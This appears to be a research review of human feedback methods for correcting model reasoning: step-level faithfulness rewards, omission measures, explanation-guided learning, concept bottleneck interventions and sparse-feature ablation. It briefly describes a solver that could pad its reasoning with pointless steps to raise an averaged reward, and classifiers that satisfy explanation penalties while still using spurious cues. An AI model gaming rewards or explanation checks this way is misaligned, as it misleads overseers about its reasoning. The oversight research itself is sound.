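Annotators agree more when they have fixed units and a clear question. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) asked people whether each step of a language model's written reasoning was faithful to the documents the model had been given. A step counts as faithful if the documents support it or it follows logically from them. Trained annotators labelled 2,044 steps, with a kappa of 0.82 on faithfulness and 0.75 on error type. The researchers chose reasoning on which AI judges disagreed, so the cases were not easy, although annotators could reject unsuitable ones.

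Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still reached the right answer. In one example, a model had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but its reasoning used the true statement that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which didn't appear in the documents. An overseer who only checked whether each statement was true might miss this fault, which matters if the user needs an answer based on the documents.

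Pham and colleagues then used step labels in training. Three AI judges labelled the training data, and a small reward model learned to predict those labels. During reinforcement learning, the solver's reward was the sum of a reward for its answer and the share of its steps that the reward model classified as faithful. The table shows results for the smallest and largest solvers. Answer scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and faithfulness is the average share of steps that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated faithful.

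| Solver and reward | Answers, logic questions | Answers, fact-finding questions | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 |

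Training on answers alone made both models better at answering but less faithful. Adding the step reward improved both their answers and their faithfulness. The faithfulness scores aren't fully independent, because the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had also helped label the training data, but a second judge, Gemma, gave the same ranking.

The training averaged the step labels into one number for the whole solution, so every token got the same training signal regardless of where the errors were. The improvement therefore shows that judging faithfulness step by step is useful even if the solver never learns which step failed. Averaging also means a solver could raise its reward by adding safe but pointless steps, since a solution with one unfaithful step scores 0.75 if it has four steps and 0.90 if it has ten.

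### Missing information has no span

An overseer can't highlight information that the model left out. This is a serious limit because 75 per cent of the answers in Wu and colleagues' dataset omitted information that the source passages contained. In nearly a third of the places where annotators found something missing, the missing information was part of the answer to the question, not just helpful background.

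*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two sides of the problem with a pair of measures:

precision = true claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = required facts in the answer ÷ all required facts

Suppose a good answer needs ten facts and the model gives three, all true. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.3. An overseer looking for false passages would find nothing to mark. Training on such marks could even make the omissions worse, because a model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that rewarding precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers.

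Sometimes the overseer can mark the missing material in the source text. Wu and colleagues' annotators marked the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used, and translation annotators can mark words in the original text. Even then, Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between people marking omissions had an F1 of only 0.36. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators attach the reason "generic or incomplete" to a passage in the answer, which at least gives the rewriting model a place to add something.

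These solutions work only if a source contains the missing fact or the answer has a passage where it obviously belongs. If a chatbot recommends a medicine from memory and leaves out a dangerous interaction, every sentence it wrote may be true and relevant. An overseer who knows about the interaction can describe it in a written critique, but has no faulty passage to mark.

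## Does showing a model which evidence to use fix its reasons?

An overseer can highlight relevant or irrelevant evidence in the input instead of marking faults in the output. In *explanation-guided learning*, training pushes an explanation of the model's output, such as a saliency map, to agree with these highlights.

Showing a model which evidence to use is usually meant to correct one that is accurate for a bad reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model associated asthma with lower risk because the asthma patients in its data had received better care. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put asthma patients in danger.

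### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross and colleagues explain a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input feature changed slightly. An annotator marks the irrelevant features, and training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × weight size

right answers = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk × log ŷ_nk

right reasons = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

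weight size = Σ_i θ_i²

The index n runs over the cases, k over the classes and d over the input features. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability, and the θ_i are the model's weights. A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The right-reasons part therefore grows only when the prediction is sensitive to a feature the annotator marked, and cases without marks add nothing to it.

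The loss shrinks gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, for two reasons. When a model is confident, small changes even to relevant features should barely affect its output, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on those features should be.

A classifier with two features shows the effect. Suppose x₁ is real evidence and x₂ is a spurious cue. In the training data, both are 1 in every positive case and −1 in every negative case. The classifier computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives the positive class probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). If the annotator marks x₂ as irrelevant, the right-reasons part of the loss for each case is w₂² × (1 − 2p)².

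| Score | Probability of the right class in training | Right-reasons penalty | Probability of the right class when the cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | 0.98 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.98 | 3.7 | 0.50 |
| 4x₁ | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

Outcome labels can't distinguish between these classifiers, because all three give the same probabilities in training. The weight-size part of the loss favours the second, since 2² + 2² is less than 4². The right-reasons penalty favours the third, and with the paper's settings (λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.0001) it easily outweighs the weight-size part.

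The researchers tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in training but is random in the test. A small network that reached 96 per cent on ordinary digits scored only 55 per cent on this test. Penalising its sensitivity to the squares restored its accuracy to the level it had reached on ordinary digits. The researchers knew exactly where to put the marks because they had added the squares themselves.

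Marking a small share of the images may be enough. On a simpler set of coloured grids, where two rules both gave the right answer, marking about 5 per cent of the images made the network switch rules. When every training batch included some of the marked images, marking 50 (0.2 per cent) was enough.

Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same spurious cue, a model that uses the cue will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons parts of the loss are about equal in size.

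### Correcting explanations case by case

An overseer may not know what to mark until they see what the model is using. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes a loop in which the model selects a case, predicts its label and highlights the parts that most affected the prediction. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the highlight is wrong, the person marks the parts that shouldn't count.

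A program then copies the case, changes the marked parts at random and keeps the label. In the two-feature example, correcting the positive case (1, 1) could add (1, −1), also labelled positive. The classifier that relies mostly on the cue gives this new case a 0.12 probability of being positive, so the ordinary classification loss moves weight onto the real evidence. The model receives the correction as an outcome label on an edited case, with no penalty on its explanations.

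Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothing with decoy squares. Accuracy rose from 48 to 82 per cent with one edited copy of each image, and more copies raised it above the 85 per cent achieved with the gradient penalty. However, a program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete.

Seventeen students also saw three training sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 6 believed the machine had learned the correct rule. When the explanations eventually matched the rule, 11 believed it had, compared with 2 when the explanations never matched. Explanations can change people's judgement of a model, which is a problem if the explanations are wrong.

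*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods of this kind on image classifiers. On its version of the clothing pictures, an uncorrected classifier scored 58.3 per cent. The gradient penalty raised the score to 89.4 and edited copies raised it to 87.7, compared with 89.1 for training on images without decoys. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrections and the edited copies needed considerably more, so an hour of marking probably improves a classifier more with the penalty.

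They also tested bad feedback on decoy digits. The gradient penalty gained 19.9 points with correct marks, 19.6 with incomplete ones and only 3.3 with arbitrary ones, as expected of a method that uses the feedback. Another method, CDEP, gained 18.2 points with correct marks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so its improvement depended very little on what the overseer marked. Without the test of arbitrary marks, that improvement would have seemed to come from the feedback.

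### A better explanation from the same computation

The main weakness of explanation-guided learning is one it shares with CRAYON. A model can satisfy a loss on its explanation while still using the cue. The two-feature example has a loophole of this kind. Suppose a more flexible classifier replaces 3x₂ with

3 × (3x₂ − x₂³) ÷ 2

This curve is flat at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero in every training case. But the cue still adds or subtracts 3, and reversing it still cuts the probability of the right class to 0.12. The penalty doesn't detect this because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the cue, and reversing the cue is a large change.

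Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found this behaviour in a small trained network. Its decision boundary did not depend on the cue near each training point but curved with it overall. Forcing the network to be much smoother fixed the problem. They also proved, for a simpler class of model, that the gradient penalty limits the effect of larger changes only when the model is very smooth. But strong smoothing can weaken a model's response to real evidence.

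Text classifiers have a different loophole. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to make its explanation match highlights of the important words. In one version, the explanation was the top layer's attention, the weight it gives to each word position. But the lower layers have already mixed information between positions, so attention on the word "brilliant" can carry information from words that nobody highlighted.

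The researchers checked the classifier with other explanation methods not used in training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers. The match columns below show how well each explanation ranks highlighted words above the rest, and a score of 50 is no better than chance. The last two columns give F1 scores on reviews from other sources. "Strict" training forces the explanation to match the highlights almost as closely as possible.

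| Explanation used in training | Match, top-layer attention | Match, DecompX | Other film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Attention through all layers, strict | 63.2 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input gradients, strict | 63.9 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

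Training on top-layer attention more than doubled the match with the highlighted words as measured by top-layer attention, but left the match measured by DecompX almost unchanged. Scores on other reviews improved slightly, mostly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly, but greater reliance on the highlighted words can't explain the improvement. Strict training on attention through all the layers did make the classifier rely on those words, but its scores fell.

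Closing the loophole gave the overseer the reasons they had asked for, but it also made the classifier worse. The highlights may leave out words that help with unfamiliar reviews. However, the experiment covers only one model and one task, and the training highlights came from a heuristic.

Friedrich and colleagues found a less complete version of the same problem in images. The table shows, in per cent, how strongly three explanation methods highlighted the decoy square in images of digits.

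| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |

Each penalty looks most successful by the measure used in training, so a developer who checked only that measure would overestimate the correction. The rise in accuracy, however, shows that most of the correction was real. On photographs of skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the highlight on the known cue from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent as measured by Grad-CAM, but only from 63.6 to 34.7 per cent as measured by LIME. Accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent.

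### Changing the input instead

Heo and colleagues use the same marks differently. Their training changes the irrelevant parts of the input and requires the right answer anyway:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

Here ℓ is the classification loss, f is the model, m marks the irrelevant features, and ⊙ restricts the change ε to those features. The maximum is over all changes up to a chosen size, so training uses the change that raises the loss most. If the cue in the two-feature example can move by 2, this change can reverse it. The curved classifier's loss then rises from 0.02 to 2.1, so training now penalizes it for relying on the cue.

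The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on three image sets. The leaf images come from a 2020 study by Schramowski and colleagues, in which classifiers judged whether a plant was diseased partly from the nutrient solution behind it. In the skin images, coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. The digit images are a harder version of the decoy test.

| Training | Leaves | Skin lesions | Decoy digits |
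|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.8 | 55.9 | 10.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2 | 60.2 | 46.2 |
| Random changes to the marked area | 64.5 | 55.2 | 19.5 |
| Most damaging changes | 78.5 | 64.4 | 51.4 |
| Most damaging changes and gradient penalty | 76.7 | 67.5 | 95.8 |

Searching for damaging changes beat the gradient penalty on every dataset. The leaf result may overstate how well the search works, because the test also altered the background, replacing it with a uniform colour.

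In the skin results, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. The uncorrected classifier had probably used a patch as evidence that a lesion was harmless, and the absence of one as evidence of cancer. The cancers never had patches, so removing the cue would have made them harder to identify. Combining the two methods limited the loss, with 70.4 per cent accuracy on cancers. A hospital might still prefer the uncorrected classifier unless the corrected one also learned to use better evidence.

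Random changes work poorly when the cue covers many pixels, because the changes average out. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which D irrelevant features each equal the label and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes, the relevant feature gets a weight of K ÷ (K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90.

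Blanking out the marked area would be simpler than using a soft penalty, and Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, recommend removing known spurious cues before training. Ross and colleagues prefer the penalty because people may mark areas imprecisely, and blanking out a badly drawn region could remove real evidence.

For text, *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains one model to select important words and another to answer. Training pushes the selected words to match human highlights. It also pushes the answer to stay the same when the model sees only those words, and to get worse when it sees only the rest. These last two tests tie the explanation to the answer more directly than attention does, and the paper reports better accuracy both on data like the training data and on data from other distributions.

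Removing the words that annotators didn't highlight can also cause problems. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, point out that ordinary training text doesn't have such gaps, so a model may fail on the shortened text for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If training includes shortened text, the model may learn to predict the label from the pattern of highlights. In the E-SNLI dataset, annotators followed different highlighting instructions for different labels, and a model that saw only their highlights was nearly always right.

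### Ruling out one wrong reason

Tao and Shokri argue that penalising a wrong reason doesn't teach the right one. Ross and colleagues trained a network on coloured grids that it could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and a harder one about the top middle. When marks ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. When marks ruled out only the corners, accuracy on small training sets fell because the network still had to find the harder rule by itself. A "no" in CRAYON similarly rejects a wrong reason without showing the right one.

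A model corrected for one bad reason may also switch to another. After Friedrich and colleagues corrected a model's reliance on the known cue in skin images, its explanations highlighted dark corners in the photographs, possibly a second spurious cue. *MiMu* (2025) cites work in which reducing a model's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on others. Rewarding attention to the right region doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a model can attend to the lesion and the patch together.

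Tao and Shokri also blame the training method, because the label loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions and leave the model stuck. They instead alternate between training on labels and adjusting a single added layer so that the model's internal features for the whole image resemble its features for the highlighted part alone.

They tested this on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, with highlights on the tip or curve of the head. They then checked whether the model could tell plain triangles from circles, rather than relying on a saliency map. With 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7 per cent for labels only, 61.6 for the gradient penalty and 77.2 for the two-stage method. With 1,000 images, it was 84.6, 82.2 and 91.6. But when foxes made up only a tenth of those 1,000 images, the two-stage method did slightly worse than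 labels alone. The tasks are tiny, but this is a good test of the model's reasons, because changing only how an explanation looks wouldn't help the model recognise a triangle.

### Highlights and written reasons for text

Human highlights can contain exactly what a text model needs. In an example Carton and colleagues give from MultiRC, a set of reading questions, Susan has five friends and calls them all. The classifier wrongly rejected "5" as the number of people she called when it was given the full passage, but accepted it when given only the parts a person had highlighted. Across the dataset, hiding the unhighlighted text raised accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent.

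The difficulty is getting the model to find this evidence when nobody has highlighted it. Carton and colleagues used a model in which one part selects words and another answers from them. Training the selector to match human highlights roughly doubled its agreement with them, from an F1 of 22.2 to 46.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.0 per cent. A classifier without a selector scored 68.1 per cent.

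The best version reached 71.2 per cent on MultiRC, a 3-point gain that is probably slightly overstated because it is the best result from 72 versions. This version penalised missed words more heavily than extra ones, selected whole sentences, and tagged the selected text as important instead of hiding the rest. Training only on highlights that led the model to the right answer didn't help. The gains on two other datasets were smaller, from 90.2 to 91.5 per cent and from 89.7 to 90.1 per cent, and the second wasn't statistically significant.

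Agreement was a poor target because it treats all mistakes alike. Randomly dropping about 40 per cent of the highlighted words eliminated their advantage, while adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. So an overseer who is unsure about a sentence should probably highlight it.

People can also write out the reasons for the right answer. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross (not the Andrew Ross who worked on the gradient penalty), Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models to give an answer followed by a written reason. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" are spurious cues for a contradiction.

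Adding written reasons to 1,000 training examples raised one model's accuracy by 2.0 points on cases where the cues mislead. Shuffling the reasons between examples lowered it by 2.5 points, so their content mattered. With much more training data, written reasons often made models rely on the cues more. Larger models within a family tended to benefit more, but results varied between tasks. On commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised one model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

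### What carries over to language models

Spurious cues affect language models that take images as well as small classifiers. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for these cues in such language models and lists snow as a cue for dog sleds and tree branches as a cue for howler monkeys. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many corrections still depend on someone knowing the cue first.

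The evidence on highlights comes from much simpler settings, so it can't show what highlights would do for a far larger model that reasons at length before it answers. Ferreira and colleagues trained small text classifiers, as did Carton and colleagues. The largest model in the study of written reasons had 774 million parameters, and it gave its answer before its reason, so the reason couldn't guide the answer. In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues left large pre-trained models to future work. One of their six methods was already slow and hard to train on small networks because it needed second derivatives.

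The loophole probably carries over. The pens question showed that training can make a model's written reasoning neater while the model still recalls the answer.

Changing the input also carries over, and it doesn't require access to the model's gradients. If the overseer changes the colour of the pens, the answer should stay at 27. If the overseer changes twelve pens to thirteen, the answer should become 29.25, and a model that recalls 27 will fail. Once someone has chosen what to vary, a program can make the variants, and outcome labels are enough to train the model on them.

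An input highlight also can't show the model how to use the evidence. A model could attend to all the right numbers in the pens question and still write 12 × 3 = 32.

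## What can be fixed by labelling a concept once?

When an overseer highlights a lake in one photograph, the mark applies only to that photograph. With a concept label, the overseer names the water instead of outlining it, and how widely the label applies depends on what they are judging. They can correct a concept's value in one case ("this bird does have webbed feet") or rule that the model should never use a concept ("ignore water").

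Both are easiest to follow in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-understandable concepts first and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions, one inside the other:

label = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, and f turns the scores into a label. Suppose a model that recognises waterbirds has only two concepts, webbed feet and water. It computes z = 4 × webbed feet + 4 × water − 3, and the probability of a waterbird is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

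| Photograph | Webbed feet score | Water score | Probability of waterbird | After correcting the feet score | After removing water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck in a forest | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Landbird by a lake | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 (score already right) | 0.05 |
| Duck on a lake, feet under water | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 (nobody can see the feet) | 0.14 |

Correcting the feet score fixes the prediction for the duck in the forest, but the next duck in a forest will need the same correction. Removing the water concept by setting its weight to zero fixes the prediction for the landbird and every other landbird by a lake. It also makes the model misclassify the third photograph, where the water score had compensated for feet that weren't visible.

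### Correcting one case at a time

Researchers call a correction to a concept's score an intervention. Interventions make most sense when a person can judge the concepts but not the label, since someone who knows the label can simply give it. They can also be slow. Singhi and colleagues tested them on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled concepts in 28 groups, such as beak colour. A standard model needed an average of 13 interventions per photograph to go from about 68 to 90 per cent accuracy. At a hypothetical five seconds each, these would take over a minute per photograph and would not improve predictions for any other photograph.

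Correction is slow partly because a standard model treats each intervention separately. If the overseer confirms that a bird has white wings, the score for a white belly doesn't change, although the two often occur together. Singhi and colleagues propose concept realignment, which adds a small network that takes the corrected and uncorrected scores as input and updates the uncorrected ones. The network is trained on the concept labels that the model already needed. The overseer is then asked about the concept whose updated score is closest to 0.5.

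With realignment, the model reached 93.9 per cent on CUB after about 16 interventions, compared with about 24 without it. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, it reached 98 per cent after 12 instead of 19. The simulated overseer took its answers from the datasets' labels, so it never made a mistake.

Realignment makes each answer more useful, but only within the same photograph. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) stores corrections so that the model can reuse them on other cases. For each case the model got wrong, a memory holds the model's internal encoding of the case and the correction. When a new case's encoding is close enough to a stored one, the model applies the stored correction automatically. The researchers set the distance threshold for a match as wide as they can without lowering accuracy.

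The table shows label accuracy in per cent. In both digit tests the concept is the digit and the label is whether it is odd or even.

| Test | Original model | With the memory | Fine-tuned on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, with very few 9s in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

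On the bird photographs that the memory matched to a stored mistake, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent. But this test favoured the memory, because the new photographs were blurred, recoloured or noisy copies of the ones with stored corrections. Fine-tuning did better than the memory on two of the three tests, and by a wide margin where colour was a spurious cue. If the fault is systematic, changing the model is probably better than patching similar cases one by one. One practical advantage of the memory is that a person can look through it and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong.

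Steinmann and colleagues also used the memory to choose which cases to show a person. The usual method picks the cases where the model is least confident. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary data, but the memory was much better at finding mistakes when the training data contained a spurious cue. On the digits with misleading colours, it ranked a mistaken case above a correct one 83 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for confidence. A model that relies on a spurious cue can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to which cases a person should check.

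### When the right answer doesn't help

Correcting every concept doesn't guarantee the right label. On face images from CelebA, Singhi and colleagues' standard model stayed below 38 per cent accuracy even with all its concepts corrected. They think the concepts didn't contain enough information.

Such a diagnosis is hard to confirm on real photographs because nobody knows the full list of concepts that matter. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a dataset for which the full list is known. It contains pictures of two types of cartoon robots, Glorps and Drents, and a rule based on body parts decides the type. An ordinary neural network without concepts got 88 per cent right. A concept bottleneck model with the correct list of concepts started at 84.5 per cent and reached 92.0 per cent when a perfect overseer corrected every concept.

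The model was then given the list that annotators would have written from the training pictures, which showed only six of the ten foot shapes. Even with every concept corrected, accuracy reached 85.7 per cent, below that of the ordinary network. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had a foot shape that wasn't on the list. The model was right on 77 per cent of those robots and 92 per cent of the others. For an unlisted foot, an overseer can truthfully answer "no" to every question about feet, but those answers don't show whether the foot is pointed or flat. Three newer designs that pass extra image information to the label didn't beat the ordinary network either.

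The overseer's mistakes matter too, and the harm they do depends on which concepts they affect as well as on their average rate. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each about 80 per cent accurate on the concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The expert's errors were spread evenly across the concepts, while the language model was guessing about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

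Correcting all the concepts lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent in a model trained on concept labels from another program, CLIP. The cause is *leakage*, where the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, a model might learn to score webbed feet at 0.93 when there is water in the picture and 0.88 when there isn't. A person would take both scores to mean "has webbed feet", but f can learn to use the difference as a sign of water. Correcting the score to 1 removes this information about water.

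Skirzyński and colleagues checked this by replacing the model's scores with its own yes/no answers, so that 0.93 and 0.88 both became 1. None of the answers changed, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. An overseer could easily run this test before making corrections. If a model does much worse with its own rounded answers, it is using something the concept names don't describe.

Developers can reduce leakage by training f on true yes/no values instead of g's scores, so f never learns to use the decimals. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), this lowers accuracy considerably. Their method replaces the scores with words. A multimodal language model describes the image in several captions, a program deletes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. This prevents leakage through the decimals, but a caption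 can still mention the lake, so the classifier may learn to rely on the lake.

An overseer can correct such a model by editing the caption. Cagliyan and colleagues added one phrase to every caption in the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each of three datasets. Accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on flowers, from 62.3 to 75.2 on everyday objects and animals, and from 41.7 to 55.5 on CUB. These gains are hard to interpret as the value of a concept label, because the phrase was always the strongest one for the true class, and an overseer would need to know that class to choose it. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to the words in the caption, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy would improve if the overseer could describe the bird without being able to name it.

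### Removing a concept from every case

A concept that the overseer removes stays removed in every future case, so this kind of label affects many more cases. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested it with six people and two kinds of image classifier. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts by itself, each a recurring type of image patch. The participants saw the ten patches that best matched each concept. Post-hoc CBM has 10 to 30 concepts, each with a name such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". The participants marked every concept that seemed spurious, and the researchers deleted those.

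Deletion alone can fail for two reasons. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted ones, as "duck-like body" would if ducks nearly always appear on water. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learned to use anything else, as with the example model when the water score was deleted and the feet weren't visible.

Ordinary retraining doesn't reliably solve this, because the spurious cue still helps predict the labels in the training data. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds this way, "water" and "bamboo" replaced the deleted backgrounds among its strongest concepts. Their method, CBDebug, uses the participants' marks to change the data in three steps.

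1. The original model scores every training image on the concepts that the person rejected. One judgement about "beach" thus becomes a beach score for thousands of images.
2. The method gives each image a weight, so that the rejected concepts no longer predict the label.
3. It adds the rejected concepts to images that fit the old pattern, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The label stays the same.

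For the second step, CBDebug shuffles the labels to make a copy of the data in which concept scores and labels are unrelated. It then trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the real data. If η is the probability that an image's combination of scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

u = η ÷ (1 − η)

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 95 of them on land. After shuffling, we expect about 50 waterbirds on water and 50 on land. For a waterbird on water, η is 50 ÷ (50 + 95), or 0.34, and the weight is 0.53. For a waterbird on land, η is 50 ÷ (50 + 5), or 0.91, and the weight is 10. With these weights, the 95 waterbirds on water count as 50 in total, and so do the 5 on land. Group labels can produce the same balance, but this method uses a few judgements about concepts to cover the whole dataset.

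The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the participants. MetaShift is another image set with a known spurious cue.

| What followed the feedback | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
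| New weights only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net had many other concepts to use and Post-hoc CBM had few. CBDebug improved performance on the worst group in all four tests, although most of the gain for Post-hoc CBM came from the new weights. The 51.9 per cent result has a standard deviation of 16 points, so one person's session could easily have turned out much better or worse than another's.

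The person's judgement was the same in every row below the first, but the result on Waterbirds with Post-hoc CBM ranged from 13.9 to 55.6 per cent depending on how the developers used it. That range is larger than most of the differences between kinds of feedback.

### Switching off features in a language model

Most language models have no layer of named concepts, so an overseer first has to find something to label. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal state into simpler parts. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

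x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is a constant. The dictionary of features is 64 times as long as the list x, but training pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at once. Ideally, each feature then stands for a single idea, such as female names.

Their test used short biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman. This is harder than Waterbirds, where 5 per cent of the images break the pattern, because there are no exceptions to flag. A classifier that predicts gender fits the outcome labels exactly as well as one that predicts profession.

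Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features that matter. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and at the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of them, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
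3. Set those features to zero in every case, which researchers call ablation.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still off.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender (counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female), so 50 is ideal.

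| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With 67 judgements and no new labelled biographies, the researchers produced a classifier that did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. If each feature took a minute to judge, the work would take just over an hour, and it changes how the classifier treats every biography. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them automatically using gender labels, and it worked better for the worst-performing group.

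SHIFT depends on features a person can understand. Marks and colleagues tried it on Pythia-70M's individual neurons and gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. If a neuron responds to both female names and hospital wards, the overseer can't label it correctly with a yes or a no. Even when they used gender labels to choose neurons, the classifier's predictions still matched gender 73 per cent of the time.

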